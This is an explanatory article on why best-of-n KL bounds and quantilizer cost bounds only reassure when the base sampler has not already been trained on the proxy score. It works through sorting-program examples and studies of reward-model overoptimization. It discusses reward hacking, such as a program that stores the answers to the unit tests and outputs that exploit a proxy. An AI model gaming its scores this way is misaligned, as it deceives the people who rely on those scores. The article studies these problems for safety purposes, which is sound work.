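# Why best-of-n KL bounds and quantilizer cost bounds depend on an untrained base distribution

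## Selecting outputs by an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling and quantilization are two methods for choosing an AI system's output using a score that its developers only partly trust. In both, a sampler such as a language model generates candidates, and the method returns one that the score ranks highly. Each method has a mathematical guarantee that limits how far the choice can depart from what the sampler would have produced on its own. These guarantees are correct, but how much safety they provide depends on the sampler, especially on whether developers have already trained it on the same score.

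### The proxy score and the errors it misses

Developers rank outputs by an imperfect score because what they want is hard to check. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of how helpful or accurate a reply is, which takes a person time and care to judge. The company therefore trains a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences, and ranks replies by its predictions. These predictions are a proxy score, a measurable score that only approximates what people want. For computer programs, the usual proxy is a set of unit tests, short automatic checks that run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

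Some outputs score well but are wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write at least 200 programs for each problem in a standard coding benchmark. They then ran the programs that passed the benchmark's own tests against a much larger hidden set of tests. Some failed, and the share that failed was higher for weaker models. Sampling until a program passes does not change the chance, on a given problem, that a passing program is wrong. When returning a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model with a heavy penalty. The tests were the same for every model, so the share of errors among high-scoring outputs depends on both the sampler and the score.

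Repeating the check may not remove these errors either, because averaging removes the verifier's random mistakes but leaves its systematic ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works through a case in which 40% of a sampler's answers are right and a fallible verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. About 56% of accepted answers are then correct. Taking the majority verdict of very many calls to the verifier lowers that figure to 50%, because 60% of the wrong answers pass on most calls.

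A proxy with flaws like these can still be a reasonable initial choice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers pick a score because it tracks their goal over the range of behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. They formally define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true goal under a stated "base policy", and they call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy makes true performance worse than the base policy's. A score that works well on one distribution of behaviour may therefore work badly on another.

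### Measuring what selection changes

The base distribution is the distribution over outputs that the sampler draws candidates from before any selection. Cost is the non-negative amount of harm or error in an output that the proxy score does not reflect. A program that crashes during testing is bad but has no cost in this sense, because the tests catch the crash.

Best-of-n draws n independent candidates from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A q-quantilizer ranks the base distribution's outputs by the same score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the outputs' relative probabilities under the base. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer when the base consists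 of actions people are likely to take.

To illustrate both methods, suppose a model that writes sorting functions can produce only four programs, and each is scored with 20 unit tests.

| Program | Tests passed | Cost | Base probability | Best-of-2 probability | Density ratio, best-of-2 | 0.5-quantilizer probability | Density ratio, 0.5-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on every input | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
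| Sorts short lists only | 12 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Sorts correctly, but too slowly for one test | 19 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.2625 | 1.75 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Returns stored answers to the 20 test inputs | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 1.95 | 0.10 | 2 |

Best-of-2 returns the crashing program only if both draws produce it, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It returns the stored-answers program if at least one draw produces it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The crashing program makes up the entire bottom half of the distribution, so the 0.5-quantilizer discards it and doubles the probability of every other program.

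The density ratio is the probability of an output after selection divided by its probability under the base. Its largest value under best-of-2 is 1.95, and it falls on the one program that does harm. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses all the ratios into a single number: the average log ratio of new to old probability, taken over outputs of the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-2 the sum is

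0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.39 ln 1.3 + 0.2625 ln 1.75 + 0.0975 ln 1.95 ≈ 0.141 nats.

Every program the quantilizer keeps has a ratio of 2, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A divergence of zero would mean that selection had not changed the distribution.

KL divergence is an average, so a rare output can become many times more likely while adding little to the divergence. In the table, best-of-2 nearly doubles the probability of the stored-answers program, yet that program contributes only 0.065 nats. This matters when rare outputs cause the harm. Expected cost rises from 0.05 under the base to 0.0975 under best-of-2 and 0.10 under the quantilizer. The two increases are similar even though the quantilizer's divergence is almost five times that of best-of-2.

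Researchers nonetheless use KL divergence as the standard measure of optimization pressure, or how strongly a process has favoured high proxy scores. OpenAI describes it as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". Keeping it small also has a practical benefit, because a model close to its reference has probably kept most of the reference's abilities (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). Both uses require a stated reference distribution, because the divergence is measured from it.

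### The two guarantees

The KL divergence of best-of-n's output distribution from the base distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

The small case satisfies both bounds. With n = 2, the KL divergence is 0.141 nats, below the bound of 0.193. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer's expected cost exactly equals the bound of 0.05/0.5 = 0.10.

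Both statements compare the selected output only with the base distribution, not with any earlier one. Suppose the model in the table originally produced the stored-answers program once in 10,000 attempts, and training on the same 20 tests raised the rate to one in 20. Every number in the table would stay the same. Best-of-2 would still be 0.141 nats from its base, although it would return the stored-answers program 975 times as often as the model produced it before the training. The earlier model is an original reference, which is a distribution fixed before any training on the proxy score. The later model is a trained base, which is a base distribution already trained or filtered on that score.

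### One error in a thousand

For example, a base sampler might produce an error once in 1,000 outputs. The error has cost 1 and every other output has cost 0, so the base's expected cost is 0.001. The proxy score ranks these errors above all other outputs.

That ranking is the worst possible. Best-of-n returns an error whenever at least one of its n candidates is an error, and a quantilizer with q of at least 0.001 has every error in the pool it draws from. Real scores usually put some errors at the top and others lower down, so the example overstates the harm that a typical proxy does. It is still useful because the score gives no protection, so any protection must come from the rarity of errors in the base distribution.

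### A false theorem and an unmet premise

If the base errs once in 1,000 samples, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 0.01. This bound depends on an inequality and a claim about the sampler, either of which could in principle be wrong.

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, for any base distribution and any non-negative cost. If the base errs one time in five, this limits the expected cost of the 0.1-quantilizer to 2, which is useless because no output in the example costs more than 1. The inequality still holds, but this sampler lacks the low expected cost that made the bound reassuring.

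In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) makes the premise a formal assumption. Human demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the expected loss that the explicit score omits is at most k. If the omitted part can only be a loss, a q-quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. The theorem holds for every k, but whether k is small is an empirical question about the demonstrations. Similarly, for best-of-n, a small divergence from the base distribution implies little exploitation of the score only if the base distribution itself involves little exploitation.

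Software verification has a close parallel. In April 2026 a programmer set an AI agent to attack lean-zip, a data-compression program with proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step of a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that more than 105 million test runs turned up no memory errors in the verified code, but did turn up a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in the Lean runtime. The runtime is the code that runs every Lean program, and the proofs depend on it being correct. The bug does not invalidate the theorem that decompression undoes compression. The agent also crashed the program's archive reader, about which nothing had been proved. Earlier, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reported 16 bugs in three verified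 systems and traced them to assumptions that did not hold in practice.

To find out whether a sampler has become full of errors, an engineer needs to know what it was like before training, what score the training used, and how often it now produces outputs that score well but harm the user. Rechecking the derivation of the 1/q bound won't reveal those errors.

### What "base" can mean for a language model

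Language models usually have several candidates for the base, because developers train them in stages and save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The next stage is demonstration training, or supervised fine-tuning, which *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes as learning to imitate example dialogues. Many developers then add a preference stage, often using direct preference optimization, in which the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

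In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that this stage can reinforce only attempts the model already makes. If the model occasionally uses a trick that scores well, reinforcement learning can therefore make that trick common.

One training process can produce many checkpoints, as it did for Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material and then training on long documents. The version that reasons before answering was then trained with demonstrations, preferences and reinforcement learning, while another went straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement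 learning. The team released a checkpoint from every stage. Even the one called Olmo 3 Base doesn't model only found text, because the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data.

Authors use the word "base" differently. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares checkpoints from four successive stages and uses "base" only for the pretrained one. But when someone runs best-of-n on the finished model, the candidates come from the last checkpoint, so that checkpoint is the base distribution in the guarantee.

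Reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty on KL divergence from a frozen reference model, and the choice of that model varies too. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it is typically the checkpoint after training on demonstrations and before any reinforcement learning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) allows either that checkpoint or the pretrained model. Two teams can therefore report the same number of nats but measure from different reference models. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has overlooked which model should serve as the reference.

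One commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on the forum LessWrong, suggests building a quantilizer on a language model from before any reinforcement learning, provided that one trusts the model to predict the safe distribution correctly. That is a sensible default, but a model can be trained toward a score without reinforcement learning. For example, developers build demonstration sets by sampling answers until one passes a verifier, a practice that Stroebl and colleagues discuss. If the verifier runs the same unit tests that later rank the candidates, a model trained on those demonstrations has already been trained toward the score. Conversely, a model that has been through reinforcement learning on the tone of its chat replies may still count as untrained with respect to a set of sorting tests.

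## Best-of-n from a model trained only on demonstrations

The simplest setting for the best-of-n guarantee is a language model that has learned only from human-written demonstrations and has not yet been trained on the proxy score. The base distribution is then also the original reference, so the KL divergence from the base covers all the optimization applied with that score. OpenAI researchers worked in this setting between 2020 and 2022, when they introduced the KL formula and measured how selection by a proxy affects quality.

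### Deriving the formula

Best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates, so the derivation can replace each output's score with its quantile, the probability that a new draw from the base scores no higher. An output at quantile 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base produces. Suppose for now that no single output has a noticeable share of the base's probability and that no two outputs tie. The quantile u of a single draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, so the draw is as likely to land in the top tenth as in any other tenth.

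The highest of n draws lies below u only when all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative of u^n is the density of the winner's quantile:

n·u^(n−1)

A single draw has density 1 at every quantile, so this expression is also the density ratio of an output at quantile u. With n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the very top, about 3.9 at quantile 0.9 and about 0.02 at the median. KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over the winners:

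KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

Integrating by parts, the last integral equals the boundary term u^n log u, which is zero at both ends, minus the integral of u^(n−1), which is 1/n. The integral is therefore −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL bound does not depend on the proxy score. For a given n, a meaningless score, such as a text's position in a random shuffle of all possible texts, would give the same number of nats as an excellent one.

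A quantilizer that keeps the top 1/n of the base distribution has a KL divergence of log n from it. Best-of-n has a lower divergence, by a little less than one nat, because the sample it selects can fall outside the top 1/n. For large n this happens about 37% of the time.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average quantile of the winner | Chance of returning the one-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 1.0% |
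| 100 | 3.62 | 0.990 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.99998 | almost 100% |

The last column uses the earlier one-in-1,000 example, in which best-of-n returns an error with probability 1 − 0.999^n. At first this probability grows almost in proportion to n, while the divergence grows by only about 2.3 nats with each tenfold increase in n. At n = 100, the sampler's divergence from its base is 3.62 nats and the error is 95 times as likely as under the base, close to the maximum possible factor of 100.

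### From an equation to an upper bound

The formula goes back to a footnote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) stated it without a derivation. They were training models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and used best-of-n to test how well automatic scores held up under selection. Starting from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, they took the best of up to 2,048 samples, which is about 6.6 nats by the formula. They selected with three reward models and with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE gave clearly worse summaries than selecting by the reward models, and quality seemed to start degrading after much less selection.

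Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao repeated the formula in their 2022 post for OpenAI, with the condition that the base has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. A language model can't literally meet this condition. Its vocabulary and reply length are finite, so it can produce only finitely many texts, and at least some of them have positive probability.

Beirami and colleagues showed that for such samplers the formula is an upper bound, not an equality. One way to picture their proof is to lay the outputs along the line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, giving each a stretch as wide as its base probability. Over a stretch from a to b, the smooth calculation uses a density ratio that rises from n·a^(n−1) to n·b^(n−1). A single output can have only one ratio, which is the average over its stretch, (b^n − a^n)/(b − a). Replacing varied ratios with their average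 never increases the divergence, so the sum over all stretches is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

In the earlier example with four sorting programs, the true divergence for best-of-2 is 0.052 nats below the formula's value. The crashing program accounts for 0.048 nats of that difference because it has half of the base probability. The stored-answers program has only 5% of the base probability and accounts for about 0.00001 nats.

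The formula's error depends on how often the sampler repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared base probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws are identical. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1, so that the n candidates are almost certainly all different. At n = 1,000, a δ of five in a billion keeps the error within 0.01 nats. A sampler writing long, varied replies may well meet this condition, but one answering "What is the capital of France?" does not. When one answer holds a substantial share of the probability, the error can grow without limit as n increases.

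The correction matters less for safety than it might seem, because the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the base. Graphs that treated it as exact overstated how much divergence best-of-n needed to reach its scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld et al., 2025) describes the formula as a bound, though other authors still use it as an exact value.

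The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that every output has a different score. Unit tests often violate this assumption because many programs pass the same number of tests. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the bound with ties allowed, provided that outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities after selection. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition. His proof uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result that passing two distributions through the same procedure cannot increase the divergence between them. He also showed that the bound holds with equality when each output has its own score and the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

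Mroueh's method also bounds total variation distance, the most by which selection can change the probability of any set of outputs. The bound is (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)), or about 0.70 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. At n = 10, a KL divergence of 1.40 nats is therefore compatible with moving about 70% of the probability to different outputs. The method also bounds the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1 under the base, by (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about 4.3 at n = 10 and 499 at n = 1,000. For rare errors, chi-squared is more informative than KL because its bound grows roughly in proportion to n, as the error rate in the table does until it approaches 1.

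### Measuring quality as selection increases

The formula gives the distance from the base but not how quality changes as that distance grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

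Their starting policies (a policy is a model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs) were GPT-3 models that they had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which answer counted as preferred. The researchers produced 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, held back 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

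To avoid rerunning best-of-n for each value of n, the researchers drew one large pool of answers for each prompt and considered every subset of size n. If the pool has N answers, the one ranked i-th from the bottom ranks highest in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C counts combinations. Weighting each answer's gold score by the fraction of subsets in which it ranks highest, then adding the results, gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gold score of best-of-n.

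With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and their values depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve is α√KL − β·KL. The square-root term dominates near the base, so the gold score rises at first, but further out the linear term pulls it back down. With d = √KL, the score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It returns to the starting policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates, and the gain disappears at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million.

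The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubted that the curve holds very close to the starting policy. They tried two forms with a finite slope there, but one extrapolated substantially worse and the other needed an extra parameter.

They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and reported that their fitted laws predicted accurately. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, although it comes from one set of prompts and one family of models. They also saw visually similar results in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web.

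Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with parameter count. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

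These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also printed the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect measure of answer quality. Gao and colleagues said their main limitation was that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want.

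### Why the gold score rises and then falls

At low n, selection mostly finds better answers because the proxy learned from answers much like the ones it is now ranking. Some of the apparent gain is still noise. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise and that both are normally distributed. When selection raises the proxy score by one point, the gold score rises on average by

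Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of noise slows the gold score's rise but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so something else must have contributed.

The researchers attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy might reward length without limit, and strong selection would then favour answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They linked β mainly to this effect, which would explain why β shrank as the proxies grew, since larger proxies may be more robust on unfamiliar answers. They did not expect their results to cover policies that deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models were too weak to do, and they cautioned that the curves might break down for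 models that could.

The size of the proxy's largest errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When the error in the reward has light tails, meaning extreme errors are very rare, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base policy.

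Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out a similar account for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the wider spread, the best incorrect answer catches up at about

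n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, n* drops to about 7. The two maxima are roughly equal at n*, but accuracy may be highest at a different n.

Yano and colleagues tested this account on 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 sampled answers, and scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models. The problems were in mathematics or programming and had verifiable answers, so judging correctness did not require another reward model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance. Accuracy under best-of-n often rose more slowly than the chance that at least one candidate was correct, and in some settings it levelled off or fell.

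These results show a weakness in judging a sampler by KL divergence alone. At the same n, two base models can have almost the same KL divergence while one is still improving and the other is past its peak. The difference depends on how each model's wrong answers score under the proxy, which the KL formula doesn't account for.

### Why the starting policy was suitable

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the starting policy could not already have been optimized against the proxy, because it learned from human demonstrations before the proxy reward models existed. Those models were trained later, on comparisons of a policy's answers. Any exploitation of the proxy at zero divergence was therefore an accidental result of imitating people, and all divergence from the starting policy came from optimizing against the proxy.

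The setup's second advantage was that the starting distribution was close to where the proxy was most accurate, because the training comparisons consisted of answers from a policy. Moving away from that distribution therefore meant moving away from the data the proxy was trained on. If the researchers had started from a model already trained on the same proxy, their horizontal axis would still have begun at zero, but the gold score might already have been near or past its peak.

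The experiments provide good evidence about typical quality near a demonstration-trained base, but much weaker evidence about rare harms, because the gold score is an average over answers. If one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that lowers its score by ten points, the average falls by only 0.01, which would be hard to see on these curves.

### Later experiments with the same design

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. To look for one, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer and larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats.

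Its theoretical part models gold scores as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and contains no information about the scores of any others. However cleverly someone uses the data, the expected gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further divergence cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

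In the experiments, the highest gold score grew approximately as √(log M). For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M, so that experiment hardly distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The advantage of the square-root form was clearer for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model could not do. Their results therefore show the score achievable with a given amount of data, and a developer who chooses n without gold scores may get a lower one.

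They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a ready-made instruction-following model, as their base rather than training a policy on demonstrations themselves. It had not been trained on their proxies, which did not exist until they had collected its answers, but it may have been optimized against similar scores. If its developer had used reward models with the same flaws, the base might already have favoured some of the errors that the new proxies reward. Gao and colleagues raised a related concern about their own synthetic setup, because different reward models can be substantially correlated.

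A smaller experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar split between proxy and gold scores. It used Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters and varied n from 1 to 405, which it converted to 0 to 5 nats by treating the formula as an equality. Of the three proxies compared, the conventional reward model gave its selected answers the highest scores, but the gold model rated those answers lowest.

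### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues got clean, predictable curves using KL divergence when the optimization method was fixed, but they warned against using it to compare how much different methods optimize. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that when the two methods reached the same average reward, human judges rated the summaries about equally good, but the model trained by reinforcement learning was further from the supervised baseline.

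Part of the reason is that best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the previous step. Best-of-n's divergence from the starting policy grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, that divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the score. Suppose a base model begins one reply in 50 with "Sure", and training makes it begin every reply that way without otherwise changing what it writes. This change adds log 50, or about 3.9 nats, of KL divergence, which is more than best-of-100 adds. If the opening word doesn't affect the proxy score, none of those nats come from optimizing it.

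A large change in behaviour can also require very little KL. Raising a harmful behaviour from one reply in 10,000 to one in 100 takes as little as 0.036 nats. Gao and colleagues gave both reasons in general terms, noting that a change unrelated to the reward can increase KL and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with very little KL. Inverting the formula therefore cannot convert the KL of a model trained by reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of best-of-n candidates.

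Gao and colleagues suggested the proxy score as another measure of how much optimization has occurred. The gold scores for the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning still began with a wider gap between proxy and gold and later reached a higher gold peak, so the methods aren't interchangeable by this measure either.

When they added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the proxy score at a given divergence rose, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty affected quality much as stopping the training early would, though the researchers cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

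## A quantilizer over actions people ordinarily take

A quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, which here is ordinary human behaviour. This limit applies to every action separately, whereas a limit on KL divergence applies to an average. Taylor designed the method for powerful AI systems whose goals leave out something their operators care about. MIRI gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

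### How a quantilizer chooses

We construct a q-quantilizer by ranking the actions from highest to lowest proxy score and adding up their base probabilities from the top until the total reaches q. We write p(a) for an action's base probability and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer.

- An action above the cutoff gets Q(a) = p(a)/q.
- The action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability remains.
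- An action below the cutoff gets zero.

If several actions tie at the cutoff, Taylor's definition divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base can produce.

In the earlier example with four sorting programs, setting q = 0.1 raises the probability of the stored-answers program from 0.05 to 0.5. The correct but slow program has a base probability of 0.15, but the cutoff leaves only a third of that in the top tenth, so it gets the other 0.5. Expected cost rises from 0.05 to 0.5, an increase of exactly ten times.

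### Proving the cost bound

The proof starts from the cap on each action's probability:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Actions above the cutoff have probability exactly p(a)/q, which meets this limit, and actions below the cutoff have probability zero. The action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. It and the actions above it have a total base probability of at least q, so its own base probability p(a) is at least q minus the total above it. Dividing by q shows that the remaining probability is at most p(a)/q.

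Multiplying both sides by the cost c(a) and summing over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. This step needs c(a) to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. One of Taylor's definitions guarantees this by counting an action's cost as how much worse it is than doing nothing, or zero if it is better. The bound holds for all non-negative cost functions, so nobody has to know the cost function to use it.

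Conversely, if a selection rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the rule would violate the cost bound for a cost function that is zero everywhere except on that action. The bound therefore holds for every possible cost function only if the cap holds for every action.

### Why filling the best actions first is optimal

Many selection rules satisfy the cap, including the base distribution. Among them, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. If a rule gives some probability to a low-scoring action while a higher-scoring action is still below its limit, moving a little probability from the lower action to the higher one raises the expected score and stays within the cap. No such improvement is left only when the best actions have reached their limits, and the resulting rule is a quantilizer.

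In the sorting example, best-of-2 and the 0.5-quantilizer both keep every density ratio at or below 2. On average, the base passes 7.45 tests, best-of-2 passes 11.6, and the quantilizer passes 14.9. Best-of-2 does worse than the quantilizer because it still returns the crashing program a quarter of the time.

A limit on KL divergence would give much weaker protection against rare errors. In the one-in-1,000 example, a 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 2.30 nats from its base and returns an error at most 1% of the time. Another selection rule with the same divergence could return an error 43% of the time if it made errors 430 times as likely as under the base and left the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged.

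### The premise about the base

In 2016 Taylor stated the premise of a low-cost base as a limit on how far the proxy is from the truth. Let g(a) be an action's proxy score and f(a) its true value. The premise is that |g(a) − f(a)|, averaged over the base distribution, is at most k. The gap is a non-negative cost, so its average under the quantilizer is at most k/q, and

expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

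Taylor's agent acts only when this lower limit is above zero, the value of doing nothing. Actions the base almost never takes add little to the average, even if the proxy is badly wrong about them. The cap on probabilities prevents the quantilizer from choosing these actions often.

How selective the agent should be depends on k. Suppose proxy scores under the base are uniform between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.001, the best q is about 0.045 and the guarantee is about 0.955. With k = 0.125, both are 0.5. With k = 0.5, the best q is 1, so the agent should imitate the base, and the guarantee is zero.

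Carey put the premise into a more general setting, the robust reward problem, which consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a set of possible implicit rewards I and a distribution D of human demonstrations. True performance is U + I, but the agent is given only U and the demonstrations. k-adequacy means that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on which implicit rewards are possible.

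| Possible implicit rewards | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, gains of at most c | A quantilizer | Its average U, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q |
| Gains of any size, losses of at most c | Maximizing U or imitating D, whichever guarantees more | Highest U minus c, or average U under D minus k |
| Gains and losses of any size | Exact imitation of D | Average U under D minus k |

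Carey credited Taylor with the result for losses of any size and added the other two cases. Maximizing U has no guarantee when losses can be any size, because it may choose an action the demonstrators never took. Carey pointed out that the same can happen to an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. Such an agent often settles on a single action, and if that action is very rare in the demonstrations, k-adequacy barely limits its hidden cost.

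### Why human behaviour is a suitable base

Carey expects k to be small because a good teacher may leave things out of the explicit reward but must then demonstrate them properly. The reward should therefore cover the mistakes that teachers often make themselves. For example, a warehouse manager whose staff regularly drop boxes will probably think to penalize dropped boxes when writing a robot's reward. The manager is more likely to forget something the staff almost never do, such as blocking the fire exit with boxes to save a few steps. The omitted errors are then rare in the base distribution, as the premise requires.

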